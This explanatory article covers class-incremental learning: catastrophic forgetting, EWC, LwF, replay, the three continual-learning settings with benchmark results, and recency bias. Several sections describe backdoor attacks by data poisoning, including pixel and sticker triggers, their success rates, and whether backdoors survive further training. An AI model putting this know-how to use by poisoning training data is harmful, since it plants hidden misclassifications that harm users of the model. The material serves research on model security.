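# Class-incremental learning: why it is the hardest of the three continual learning settings, and how backdoors spread across its tasks

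## Training a classifier task by task, and planting a backdoor in it

In continual learning, one model learns a sequence of tasks. Each task is a stage of training with its own data, which are no longer fully available once the stage ends. In class-incremental learning, each task brings new classes, and the model must later choose among all the classes learned so far without knowing which task an input comes from. When a neural network trains on a new task, its performance on earlier ones tends to collapse, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi point out in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) that companies usually avoid this by retraining the whole network from scratch on all the data, which takes a lot of computation.

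A model that keeps learning keeps taking in outside data, some of which may come from an attacker. The attacker can use this data to plant a backdoor, which makes the model misclassify inputs containing a chosen pattern, called the trigger, while behaving normally on all others. A network that forgets an old task may also lose a backdoor it learned with that task, so a method meant to prevent forgetting may preserve the backdoor too.

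### How a network picks a class

A standard exercise in the field splits MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, into five tasks. The network learns to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on up to 8 and 9, training on only one pair of digits at a time. In *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), van de Ven and Tolias used a small network with two hidden layers of 400 units each.

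An image enters such a network as a list of pixel brightnesses. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, sums them, and passes the results through a simple non-linear function to the next layer. The final layer, the output head, produces one raw score for each class. This score is the class's logit. Logits can be any number, positive or negative, and a function named softmax turns them into probabilities. In the notation of Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $q_i$ its probability,

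$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the network has learned the first two tasks and receives a picture of a 1. The calculation below uses invented logits.

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| $e^{\text{logit}}$ | 2.72 | 20.09 | 7.39 | 1.00 |
| Probability | 9% | 64% | 24% | 3% |

The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, here the 1. During training, classifiers mostly measure how wrong an answer is with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. The loss for this picture is 0.44, but it would be 2.44 if the correct label were 0. Training changes the weights in many small steps that reduce the loss. Because the probabilities must add up to one, each step tends to raise the logit of the correct class and lower the logits of the other classes.

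A designer can give the network one output head for all tasks or a separate head for each. With separate heads, the softmax for the first task covers only the logits of 0 and 1, leaving out 2 and 3, and the same picture gets 12% for 0 and 88% for 1. But separate heads help only if something outside the network indicates which head to read. Researchers later divided continual learning into three settings, partly by whether that information is available at test time.

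### The discovery of catastrophic forgetting

In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen used a network that did sums to show that new training can disturb old knowledge more than researchers had expected. Researchers had expected some disturbance, but Hinton and colleagues had conjectured in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for new material would mostly cancel out in their effect on the old. McCloskey and Cohen's network had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. It first learned the "ones", such as 1+4 and 7+1, until it made no mistakes, and then trained on the "twos".

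*Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) reports that the score of McCloskey and Cohen's network on the ones sums dropped from 100% to 57% after one run through the twos, and to 30% after a second. French's review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999), reports that it fell to 20% within five learning trials, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. Ratcliff soon found the same effect in networks of other types and sizes. McCloskey and Cohen's network had enough capacity for both sets of sums, since it learned them all without trouble when they mixed the ones and twos together in training. French attributes the forgetting to the single set of weights that stores all the knowledge, because changing those weights to fit new material moves them away from the values that suited the old.

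Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the experiment and saw a similar collapse, then tested whether the network had really lost the sums. They retrained it on the ones together with a new set, the threes. Its score on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes and to 97.5% in five, and it relearned the ones faster than it learned the threes. Much of the old knowledge had therefore survived in the weights even though the network had been giving wrong answers. French cautions that later work found deeper forgetting. A backdoor trigger that no longer works may also have left traces in the weights from which the behaviour could return.

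### Remedies for forgetting

One family of remedies, the regularisation methods, penalises changes to the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The best-known member is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). They reasoned that a large network has many settings of its weights that solve a task equally well, so that a good solution for a new task B probably lies close to the one already found for the old task A. EWC holds the search near that old solution by minimising

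$$\mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - a_i)^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable weights and $\mathcal{L}_B(\theta)$ for the ordinary loss on task B. The sum runs over the individual weights, where $\theta_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, $a_i$ is its value at the end of task A, and $F_i$ is its importance for task A. The constant $\lambda$ sets how important the old task is relative to the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with a stiffer spring for the weights that matter more. If $\lambda$ is 1 and a weight moves by 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 for a weight with an importance of 4, and 0.005 for one with an importance of 0.04.

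The importance $F_i$ comes from the Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the network's probabilities are to each weight. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026), one of the recent papers that still discuss EWC, gives it as

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i} \log p(y \mid x, \theta)\right)^2\right]$$

that is, the squared slope of the log-probability of label $y$ for input $x$ as weight $i$ changes, averaged over the data. A weight that one can nudge without altering the output gets a value near zero. The penalty also has a justification in probability theory. What the network learned from task A amounts to a probability distribution over possible weights, which then serves as the starting belief for task B. That distribution is too complicated to compute, so EWC substitutes a bell curve centred on the old weights, narrow where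 $F_i$ is large, and its negative logarithm is the penalty in the formula.

The penalty has to differ between weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues made a series of tasks from MNIST by scrambling the pixels of every image, using a different fixed order for each task. When they penalised all weights equally, the network remembered more of task A but could not learn task B properly. With EWC, it learned B without forgetting A. However, the importance values are only estimates, and they treat each weight as independent of the others. They can also be very small after an easy task, because there is almost no slope to measure once the network answers perfectly. Van de Ven and Tolias had to set $\lambda$ several orders of magnitude above the usual values before EWC worked well on pairs of digits, and even then it worked well only with a separate output head for each task.

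Another approach leaves the weights free and constrains the network's outputs. *Learning without Forgetting* (LwF; Li and Hoiem, 2016) does this with distillation, which trains one network to match the output probabilities of another, in this case an older copy of the same model. Before the network trains on the digits 4 and 5, for example, LwF runs the pictures of 4s and 5s through it and records the probabilities it gives to 0, 1, 2 and 3. Training then uses only these pictures, with none of the old digits, and minimises two losses at once. One penalises errors on the new labels, and the other penalises departures from the recorded probabilities.

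The record contains more than the old network's best guess. The network might give a particular 4 a higher probability of being a 1 than of being a 3, and such small differences carry information about how it separates the old classes. To give them more weight, LwF divides the logits by a number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. Li and Hoiem chose $T=2$. With the four logits in the table above, this lowers the largest probability from 64% to 46% and raises the smallest from 3% to 10%. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) uses the same recipe, with a frozen older copy and the same temperature. The method's weakness is that images of the new task may be a poor sample of the old one. Van de Ven and Tolias count LwF as replay, while van de Ven and colleagues in 2024 place it among methods that regularise the network's outputs, which fits better because LwF keeps no examples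 of earlier tasks.

Training on all tasks mixed together does not cause catastrophic forgetting, so replay imitates it by adding examples of earlier tasks to the current task's data. The simplest way is to keep some of the original images, called exemplars, in a memory buffer. iCaRL, a method from 2017, replays exemplars during training and also uses them to classify new images. It averages the network's internal features over each class's exemplars and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. Van de Ven and Tolias allowed it to store up to 2,000 images. Where privacy or memory limits rule out storage, a second network can learn to generate images that resemble the old ones, and an older copy of the classifier labels them. The generator is trained on the same sequence of tasks and can also forget, so its training includes images generated by its own previous version. In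 van de Ven and Tolias's experiments, the weight on generated examples grew with the number of tasks. By the fifth task, replayed data accounted for four fifths of the loss. Replay requires extra computation, and good generators are hard to train on complex images.

The remaining family, parameter isolation, gives each task its own part of the network. One method picks a random subset of hidden units for each task and switches them off during that task, so that different tasks rely on largely different units. Others add new units for every task and leave the old weights untouched, though Li and Hoiem object that the network then grows substantially and that the new parts learn poorly from small datasets. If each task gets a complete network, nothing is forgotten. But selecting the right part requires knowing which task an input belongs to, and class-incremental learning does not provide that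 information.

### Backdoors

None of these methods checks whether someone has tampered with the training data. Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting those data to change how the trained model behaves. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used it in *BadNets* to plant backdoors in image classifiers. They were concerned about users who pay someone else to train a network, or download a trained one, and test it on some of their own images before accepting it.

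In their simplest demonstration, Gu and colleagues copied some of the MNIST training images, brightened one pixel or a small group of pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a wrong label, and added them to the original training set. That corner is always dark in genuine MNIST images, so the bright pixels reliably predict the wrong label. A network that learns to respond to them reduces its loss on the poisoned copies without increasing it on the other images. Consistent with this, they found first-layer filters that seemed dedicated to detecting the trigger. In the earlier table's example, a trigger that adds 4 to the logit of the digit 0 would raise the probability the network assigns to 0 for the picture of a 1 from 9% to 84%.

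The attackers tried all 90 ways of making a network mistake one digit for another. On clean images, the error was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without the backdoor, so a user testing the network would have noticed nothing. The attack also worked when poisoned images were only 10% of the training set. In a detector of US traffic signs, stickers the size of a Post-it note caused between 90% and 94% of stop signs to be classified as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs stayed within three points of the 90% achieved without a backdoor. For one of the three stickers, however, the backdoored network's accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was 76% instead of 88%, which a user might have noticed by checking each class separately. These networks were small by present standards, and the attackers controlled the whole training procedure, which gave them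 more power than someone who can only add examples to the training data.

In a targeted backdoor, the attacker chooses the class, called the target label, that the network assigns to triggered inputs. The stop-sign attack was targeted, with "speed limit" as its target label. An untargeted backdoor only has to make the answer wrong. Gu and colleagues also built an untargeted backdoor by giving the poisoned signs random incorrect labels. On signs with a yellow square, the backdoored network's accuracy was 1.3%, compared with 82% for a network trained without poisoned signs.

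Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny, often invisible changes that cause an honestly trained network to misclassify them. An attacker making an adversarial example must search for a change that exploits an existing weakness, whereas a backdoor attacker creates the weakness during training and can choose the trigger freely. Gu and colleagues expected that a cure for adversarial examples would not remove backdoors, because classifiers are meant to pick out features of the input and act on them.

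A backdoored model is evaluated on two measures, clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that the model classifies correctly, which an attacker wants to keep high. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs, excluding those already in the target class, that the model assigns to the target label. Without this exclusion, a perfect clean model would score 10% on a test with ten equally common digits and 0 as the target label. Gu and colleagues reported the complement, the error measured against the attacker's labels. For the single-digit attacks this was at most 0.09%, which means a success rate of at least 99.91% on the digit under attack. In a continual learner, the rate also needs to be compared with the rate on untriggered inputs, because a network that has forgotten its early tasks may assign most old images to recent classes.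 If the target label is one of those classes, the attack will seem to succeed even if the trigger has no effect. For an untargeted backdoor, the corresponding measure is the loss of accuracy that the trigger causes.

*BadNets* also contains an early test of whether a backdoor outlasts further training. It retrained a backdoored network for US signs on clean images of Swedish ones. The new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. When the original network had no backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%. The neurons that had responded to the trigger before the retraining still did so afterwards. This was a mild test because the retraining replaced only the last three layers and left the earlier ones, which contained the trigger detectors, unchanged. A backdoor has much more opportunity to disappear in a continual learner that updates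 all its weights on every new task.

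## The three settings are separated, 2017 to 2019

By 2017 researchers disagreed about whether EWC worked. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had trained one network on a long series of scrambled versions of MNIST with only a modest rise in errors, whereas earlier attempts had managed two versions at most. They concluded that it was possible to overcome catastrophic forgetting. Kemker, McClure and colleagues (2017) argued in *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* that the problem remained unsolved. They tested EWC and four other methods on MNIST, photographs of 200 bird species and recordings of 100 kinds of sound. The methods did well on MNIST but much worse on the birds and sounds, and which one did best depended on the data and how the training was organised.

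One possible explanation was that MNIST is too easy, but the way researchers divided the data into tasks also mattered. Pfülb and Gepperth (2019) found this in *A comprehensive, application-oriented study of catastrophic forgetting in DNNs* when they trained networks on two tasks in a row. If the second task was a scrambled version of the first, no network forgot anything, not even a plain one that failed every other test. EWC gave some protection when a network learned nine classes and then a tenth, but could not prevent forgetting when the network learned five classes and then another five.

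### What the model knows at test time

In 2018 three groups traced much of the confusion to the information the model receives during testing. *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* (Farquhar and Gal, 2018) gives the example of a network that has learned the first four pairs of digits and is then given an image of a 1. The network may classify it as a 7, which it learned more recently. If the test also specifies that the image comes from the first pair, the network only has to choose between 0 and 1, and may well get it right.

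The invented logits below show how this can happen after two tasks. The picture is a 1, and training on 2s and 3s has raised the logit for 2.

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Probability, choosing among all four | 2% | 11% | 83% | 4% |
| Probability, choosing between 0 and 1 | 12% | 88% | | |

Farquhar and Gal tested EWC and a related method, variational continual learning, which keeps a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value. With one output head for all ten digits, both methods completely forgot every pair of digits except the latest. With a separate head for each pair, both succeeded. They also succeeded when the network was trained with a shared head but every output except the two digits of the correct task was blocked at test time. Training was the same as in the failed shared-head test, so the network must have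 kept the knowledge needed to separate the digits within each pair. It could not identify which pair a picture came from.

Such differences also made comparisons between methods unfair. *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2018) gives the example of context-dependent gating, which switches off a random subset of hidden units for each task. The paper that introduced gating reported a large improvement over the best existing methods, but gating requires the task's identity at test time, and the competing methods had worked without it.

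### Two questions, three settings

Van de Ven and Tolias defined three settings by whether the model is given the task identity at test time and, if not, whether it must infer it. In task-incremental learning (Task-IL), the model is told which task each input belongs to. The other two settings don't provide this information. In domain-incremental learning (Domain-IL), the labels stay the same from task to task while the inputs change, so the model can answer without identifying the task. In class-incremental learning (Class-IL), the model must infer the task because each task has its own classes and the model chooses among all of them.

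The supplement to *Three types of incremental learning* (2022), a later paper from the same group, gives an example with animals. A model first learns cats and chickens, then dogs and ducks. In Task-IL it is given the pair an animal belongs to and has to choose between those two. In Domain-IL it has to tell mammals from birds. In Class-IL it has to identify which of the four animals it is shown.

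Researchers can ask all three kinds of question about the same training sequence. They most often used Split MNIST, the exercise with five pairs of digits, and Permuted MNIST, the series of scrambled images.

| Setting | Split MNIST | Permuted MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Task-IL | Given the pair, which of its two digits is it? | Given the scrambling order, which digit is it? |
| Domain-IL | Is it the first or the second digit of its pair? | Which digit is it, whatever the order? |
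| Class-IL | Which of the ten digits is it? | Which digit is it, and in which order are its pixels? |

Split MNIST presents the digits in pairs, from 0 and 1 to 8 and 9. Given a picture of a 1, a Task-IL model also receives the task's identity, so it only has to choose between 0 and 1. A Domain-IL model has two outputs, one for the first digit of every pair and one for the second, so it only has to separate even digits from odd ones. A Class-IL model has ten outputs, one for each digit, so it must also distinguish the 1 from other odd digits, such as 7.

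Every task in Permuted MNIST contains all ten digits, with the pixels in a different order. Van de Ven and Tolias's version has ten tasks, and a blank border brings each image to 1,024 pixels. The benchmark fits Domain-IL most naturally, because the labels 0 to 9 keep their meaning across tasks. In Class-IL, a 7 in the first task and a 7 in the fourth count as different classes, which makes 100 classes.

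The early successes of EWC now looked less general. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had used Permuted MNIST with shared labels, which is a Domain-IL test. Zenke and colleagues had introduced Split MNIST in 2017, along with their own regularisation method, and had given each pair of digits its own output head, which is a Task-IL test. The network did not have to identify the task in either test.

Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2018) independently arrived at almost the same division in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios*, based on what changes in the data between an old task and a new one. In Domain-IL, only the distribution of the inputs changes. In Class-IL, the distribution of the labels changes too, although all labels belong to one common list. In Task-IL, each task has a separate set of outputs, and the model needs the task's identity to select the right set. One task could even be to choose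 among five classes and the next to predict a numerical value.

Researchers already distinguished "multi-headed" networks, which have an output head for each task, from "single-headed" ones, which have one head for all tasks. That distinction describes how a network is built, while the three settings describe the conditions of the test. A network can use the task's identity without having separate heads. Context-dependent gating uses it in the hidden layers, and Farquhar and Gal's blocked outputs gave a single-headed network the same information that a multi-headed one has. The older distinction also groups Domain-IL with Class-IL, since networks in both settings usually have a single head, but the results in the two settings were very different.

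### The 2019 comparison on Split MNIST

In 2019 van de Ven and Tolias compared the main methods in all three settings. For Split MNIST every method used the same small network, trained for 2,000 steps on each pair of digits with 128 new images per step. They ran each experiment 20 times with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) and averaged the results. For comparison, they also tested a network trained on one task after another without any protection against forgetting, and a network trained jointly on the data of all tasks so far.

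The table gives the average accuracy over the five tasks in percent. The figure in brackets is how many percentage points lower this is than with joint training in the same setting. In deep generative replay, a second network generates images of earlier tasks.

| Method | Task-IL | Domain-IL | Class-IL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 87.19 (12.47) | 59.21 (39.21) | 19.90 (78.04) |
| EWC | 98.64 (1.02) | 63.95 (34.47) | 20.01 (77.93) |
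| LwF | 99.57 (0.09) | 71.50 (26.92) | 23.85 (74.09) |
| Deep generative replay | 99.50 (0.16) | 95.72 (2.70) | 90.79 (7.15) |
| iCaRL | | | 94.57 (3.37) |
| Joint training | 99.66 | 98.42 | 97.94 |

Joint training scored almost the same in all three settings, so nearly all of the extra difficulty of Class-IL comes from learning the digits in sequence.

A score of about 20% in Class-IL means that the network classifies only the last two digits correctly. Each of the five pairs counts for a fifth of the average, so a network that classified every image of the last pair correctly and every earlier image wrongly would score exactly 20%. The unprotected network's 19.90% corresponds to 99.5% on the last pair and 0% on the other four. Farquhar and Gal had observed the same pattern directly. EWC's 20.01% is above 20%, so it must have classified a few earlier images correctly, but it prevented almost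 no forgetting.

The gap between Domain-IL and Class-IL is partly due to the number of possible answers. A Domain-IL network that guessed on the first four pairs and scored 99% on the last would average about 60%, because half of its guesses would be right. The unprotected network scored 59.21%, so on average it did no better than guessing on the earlier pairs. It had forgotten them almost as thoroughly as in Class-IL, where the same forgetting lowers the score more. Replay is better evidence that Class-IL is harder, because it scored far above guessing in both settings and still lost 7.15 points in Class-IL, against 2.70 in Domain-IL.

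Poor tuning does not explain why the regularisation methods failed in Class-IL. In 2018, van de Ven and Tolias had used too weak a penalty for EWC, which scored 85.48% in Task-IL, barely above the 85.15% of an unprotected network. A much stronger penalty in 2019 raised this to 98.64%, so some of the disagreement about EWC had nothing to do with the setting. In Class-IL, the stronger penalty only raised EWC from 19.90% to 20.01%. EWC failed there even though they gave it an unfair advantage by choosing the penalty's strength based on accuracy on the test images of all tasks, which a real continual learner could not do. Synaptic intelligence, the regularisation method of Zenke and colleagues, also failed, with 19.99%.

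Hsu and colleagues found the same order of difficulty in ten runs with a network of the same size. Their EWC scored 97.70% in Task-IL, 58.85% in Domain-IL and 19.80% in Class-IL. They took their figures for LwF and generative replay from van de Ven and Tolias, so those are not independent measurements, but they tested replay with stored images themselves. Replaying about 1,100 stored images, which used no more memory than the extra values kept by a streamlined version of EWC, scored 90.78% in Class-IL. Compressing the images made room for 4,400 and raised the score to 95.59%.

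Van de Ven and Tolias found that replaying one stored example per class beat every regularisation method in Class-IL, although matching generative replay took far more examples. They concluded that replay might be unavoidable when the model is not given the task identity. They also warned that generative replay might do worse on complicated images, since MNIST images are easy to generate.

### Permuted MNIST

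For Permuted MNIST, van de Ven and Tolias used a larger network, with 1,000 units in each hidden layer, and ten tasks.

| Method | Task-IL | Domain-IL | Class-IL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 81.79 | 78.51 | 17.26 |
| EWC | 94.74 | 94.31 | 25.04 |
| LwF | 69.84 | 72.64 | 22.64 |
| Deep generative replay | 92.52 | 95.09 | 92.19 |
| iCaRL | | | 94.85 |
| Joint training | 97.68 | 97.59 | 97.59 |

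EWC scored 3.28 points below joint training in Domain-IL, the setting in which Kirkpatrick and colleagues had tested it, but 72.55 points below in Class-IL. Their original result was therefore sound. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirmed it in a replication with the same title as the original paper. EWC again greatly reduced forgetting on Permuted MNIST and on a version with rotated digits, though it learned new tasks slightly less well.

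Task-IL and Domain-IL barely differ here, apparently because most methods used the task's identity only in the output layer. Knowing the order of the pixels should help more in the lower layers, which process the pixels first. To check this, van de Ven and Tolias added context-dependent gating, which brings the task's identity into the hidden layers. Gating raised the unprotected network's accuracy from 81.79% to 90.41% and EWC's from 94.74% to 96.94%, so Task-IL is easier on this sequence too when the network uses the task's identity in its hidden layers. LwF, which uses only the new task's images, did worse than the unprotected network in both settings, presumably because images with differently scrambled pixels have nothing in common.

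Farquhar and Gal considered Permuted MNIST a poor test for the same reason. A newly scrambled image is unlike anything in the network's earlier training data, so the network's predictions have low confidence. In most real applications, new inputs resemble old ones, and the network makes mistakes with high confidence. They compared Permuted MNIST to a Mars rover whose sensors are randomly rewired whenever the terrain changes.

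Hsu and colleagues found one important exception to the failure of regularisation in Class-IL. They normally added an output for each class when it first appeared. When they instead created all 100 outputs at the start, which requires knowing the number of classes in advance, EWC's score on Permuted MNIST rose from 26.32% to 91.95%. An output created at the start learns from the first task onwards which images do not belong to its class. The same change made no difference on Split MNIST, where EWC stayed below 20%, so the exception may depend on the scrambled tasks being artificially dissimilar.

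Hsu and colleagues also showed that doing well in Task-IL does not mean forgetting is solved. They trained a network on 78 two-class tasks drawn from five image datasets. Even though the network received the task identity at test time, its average accuracy fell to 82.06% with the best EWC settings they found and to 61.06% with the worst.

### The 2022 restatement

The three settings soon became standard, but *An Appraisal of Incremental Learning Methods* (2020), which described the framework as comprehensive, argued that it did not separate them well conceptually. One difficulty is that the setting can determine whether two images belong to the same class. In Split MNIST, 0 and 2 share a label in Domain-IL but not in Class-IL.

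Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, defined the settings more formally. They replaced the word "task", which researchers used in several senses, with "context". Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of possible inputs, $\mathcal{C}$ the set of contexts, and $\mathcal{Y}$ the set of labels within a context. The model must learn a function $f$ of the following form:

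| Setting | Function |
|---|---|
| Task-IL | $f: \mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{C} \to \mathcal{Y}$ |
| Domain-IL | $f: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$ |
| Class-IL | $f: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{C} \times \mathcal{Y}$ |

The context is an input to the function in Task-IL, part of the output in Class-IL, and neither in Domain-IL. For a picture of a 1, a Task-IL model receives the picture and "first pair", and returns "second digit". A Class-IL model receives only the picture and has to return both "first pair" and "second digit", although in practice most networks predict the digit directly.

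The paper repeated the comparison on Split MNIST, with similar results. It also added Split CIFAR-100, which divides small colour photographs of 100 kinds of object into ten tasks of ten classes each. The networks in these experiments had all their outputs from the start, and EWC still failed in Class-IL on both.

| Split CIFAR-100 | Task-IL | Domain-IL | Class-IL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 61.43 | 18.42 | 7.71 |
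| EWC | 76.34 | 21.65 | 8.24 |
| Deep generative replay | 71.40 | 20.52 | 9.67 |
| Replay of 100 stored images per class | 76.43 | 39.00 | 37.57 |
| Joint training | 78.78 | 46.85 | 49.78 |

Replay of stored images scored 12.21 points below joint training in Class-IL, compared with 7.85 in Domain-IL and 2.35 in Task-IL. Deep generative replay did hardly better in Class-IL than no protection against forgetting, which confirmed the earlier warning about generated images. EWC's good score in Task-IL is less impressive given that ten small separate networks, one for each task and together no larger than the shared network, reached 76.83%.

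The original definitions applied only to training with clear boundaries between tasks. The 2022 paper removed this restriction by separating the contexts from the order in which their data arrive. If $\mathcal{D}_c$ is the distribution of the data in context $c$, then example $i$ at step $t$ comes from a mixture:

$$e_t[i] \sim \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} p_c^{t,i}\, \mathcal{D}_c$$

Here $p_c^{t,i}$ is the probability that the example comes from context $c$. With sharp boundaries, this probability is 1 for the current context and 0 for the others. If it changes gradually, one context fades into the next, and a context can return later. Real problems can also mix settings. For example, a model may have to recognise a growing list of digits (Class-IL) while the angle of the digits also changes, without having to identify the angle (Domain-IL).

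Van de Ven and colleagues tested a stream of this kind, in which each pair of digits gradually replaced the one before over 1,000 steps and the first pair returned at the end. With no protection against forgetting, the network scored 97.21% in Task-IL, 74.77% in Domain-IL and 43.06% in Class-IL. The Class-IL score is close to the 40% the network would get if it remembered only two of the five pairs, and the stream ended with the first pair replacing the last. Synaptic intelligence, adapted to work without boundaries, was no better in Class-IL, scoring 42.72%, while a method that stored 1,000 images in total scored 93.94%.

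## Why forgetting is worst when all classes compete, 2019 to 2026

In van de Ven and Tolias's 2019 comparison, a network trained without any method to prevent forgetting could still tell most old digits from the digit they were paired with in training. It couldn't use that knowledge in Class-IL, where it had to choose among all ten digits, because training on new classes lowers the logits of old ones, and training on one task at a time never teaches a network to tell classes from different tasks apart.

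### How new classes push old ones down

For an image whose correct class $y$ has probability $q_y$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\log q_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

and the slope of this loss with respect to the logit $z_i$ of any class $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} - \mathbb{1}[i=y] = q_i - \mathbb{1}[i=y]$$

The last term is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Training moves each logit against its slope. The correct class has a negative slope, so its logit rises. For every other class, the slope is the predicted probability of that class, which is always positive, so its logit falls.

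When a network trains on all classes together, each class's score is pushed down by images of other classes and up by its own. During a new task, the training data contains no images of the old classes. *Dealing with Cross-Task Class Discrimination in Online Continual Learning* (2023) points out that the loss gradients for the old classes' scores are then all positive, so training only lowers those scores. The decreases get smaller as the old classes' probabilities shrink, but they never stop entirely because a softmax probability cannot reach zero.

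Suppose a network has learned the digits 0 and 1 and now receives its first picture of a 2. The logits below are invented, and the last row shows their values if each moved by exactly its slope.

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 61% | 22% | 8% | 8% |
| Slope | 0.61 | 0.22 | −0.92 | 0.08 |
| Logit after the step | 1.39 | 0.78 | 0.92 | −0.08 |

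The logit for 0 falls furthest because 0 was the most probable wrong answer. Training changes logits only by adjusting weights, but an output layer normally adds a constant to each class's logit, and the slope of the loss is the same for that constant as for the logit. Lowering the constant for 0 lowers the logit for 0 on every image, including pictures of a 0.

By the end of the second task, the old logits might have fallen by 3 and the new ones risen by 2. For a picture of a 0, that would look like this:

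| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit before the second task | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Probability | 86% | 12% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Logit after the second task | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability | 24% | 3% | 64% | 9% |

The logit for class 0 is still 2 higher than the logit for class 1, so in Task-IL the network gives class 0 the same 88% probability as before. In Class-IL it now predicts class 2, even though it distinguishes class 0 from class 1 as well as it did before.

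The same push affects a backdoor whose target label is an old class. To succeed in Class-IL, the trigger must raise the target's logit above those of the new classes as well as the other old ones, so a trigger that was strong enough before the new task may be too weak afterward.

### Bias towards recent classes, even with replay

Replay trains the network on stored images of the old classes, but usually far fewer than the new classes have. *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) let replay methods store 2,000 images when learning CIFAR-100 in ten tasks. In the sixth task, the 50 old classes have 40 stored images each, while the ten new classes have 500 each. If a network trained on all these images together, the new classes would make up 71% of its training data but only 17% of a balanced test.

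This imbalance matters because the gradients for the output layer's biases average to zero only when the network's average predicted probability for each class equals that class's share of the training images. A network that fits its training data well will therefore favour the new classes when its predictions are uncertain.

Researchers measured the resulting bias in both the network's logits and its output-layer weights. *Bypassing Logits Bias in Online Class-Incremental Learning with a Generative Framework* (2022) tracked a replay method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, with the classes split into five pairs. After each task, the logits were much higher for the two newest classes than for the older ones. *New Insights on Relieving Task-Recency Bias for Online Class Incremental Learning* (2023) found that, in the output layer of a replay-trained network, the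 average weights were much larger for new classes than for old ones.

Distillation can pass on a bias toward recent tasks. In *SS-IL* (2020), the older copy of the network assigned most images to the task it had learned last. A new network trained to match the older copy's output probabilities learns to favour that task over earlier ones.

### Corrections for the bias

The simplest remedy leaves training alone and adjusts the logits afterwards. *Large Scale Incremental Learning* (2019) introduced a method of this kind called BiC, which keeps the logits of the old classes and changes those of the new ones:

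$$z'_k = \begin{cases} z_k & \text{if } k \text{ is an old class} \\ \alpha z_k + \beta & \text{if } k \text{ is a new class} \end{cases}$$

All new classes share $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which BiC fits on a small validation set with the rest of the network frozen. For the picture of a 0 above, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=-3$ would lower the logits of classes 2 and 3 to −1 and −3, and the network would predict 0 again. The same correction applies to triggered images, so it would help a backdoor whose target label is an old class just as much.

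BiC needs stored images of the old classes to fit its two numbers. *Dataset Knowledge Transfer for Class-Incremental Learning without Memory* (2021) adapted the idea to learners that store no images, by transferring correction values from other datasets. It also used a separate pair for each earlier stage of training, because average scores differed between classes learned at different stages.

Weight alignment shrinks the output-layer weights of the new classes until their average length matches that of the old ones. Cosine normalisation removes the effect of length by comparing only the directions of the weights and the features. *D3Former* (2022) combined cosine normalisation with logit adjustment, which adds $\tau \log \pi_k$ to the logit of class $k$ during training, where $\pi_k$ is the frequency of that class and $\tau$ sets the strength. With 500 images for a new class, 40 for an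 old one and $\tau=1$, the adjustment adds about 2.5 more to the new class's logit than to the old one's. The network has to raise the old class's logit to compensate, and the old class keeps that gain at test time, when the adjustment is removed.

*SS-IL* computed the softmax separately for old and new classes, which prevented images of new classes from lowering old classes' logits instead of repairing the effects afterwards. *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026) lists this among the tricks still in use, along with a variant that computes the softmax over only the classes in the current batch of images.

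Results from before 2025 suggest these corrections solve only part of the problem. In Kim and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, LwF scored 45.3% and BiC 52.9%. Rescaling LwF's outputs with a method from another field raised its score to 51.8%, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the same kind of bias correction. A network told which task each image came from could score well above 80% on the same images. BiC adjusts the logits of all new classes by the same rule, so it cannot separate two classes to which the network responds in the same way.

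### Classes that never meet in training

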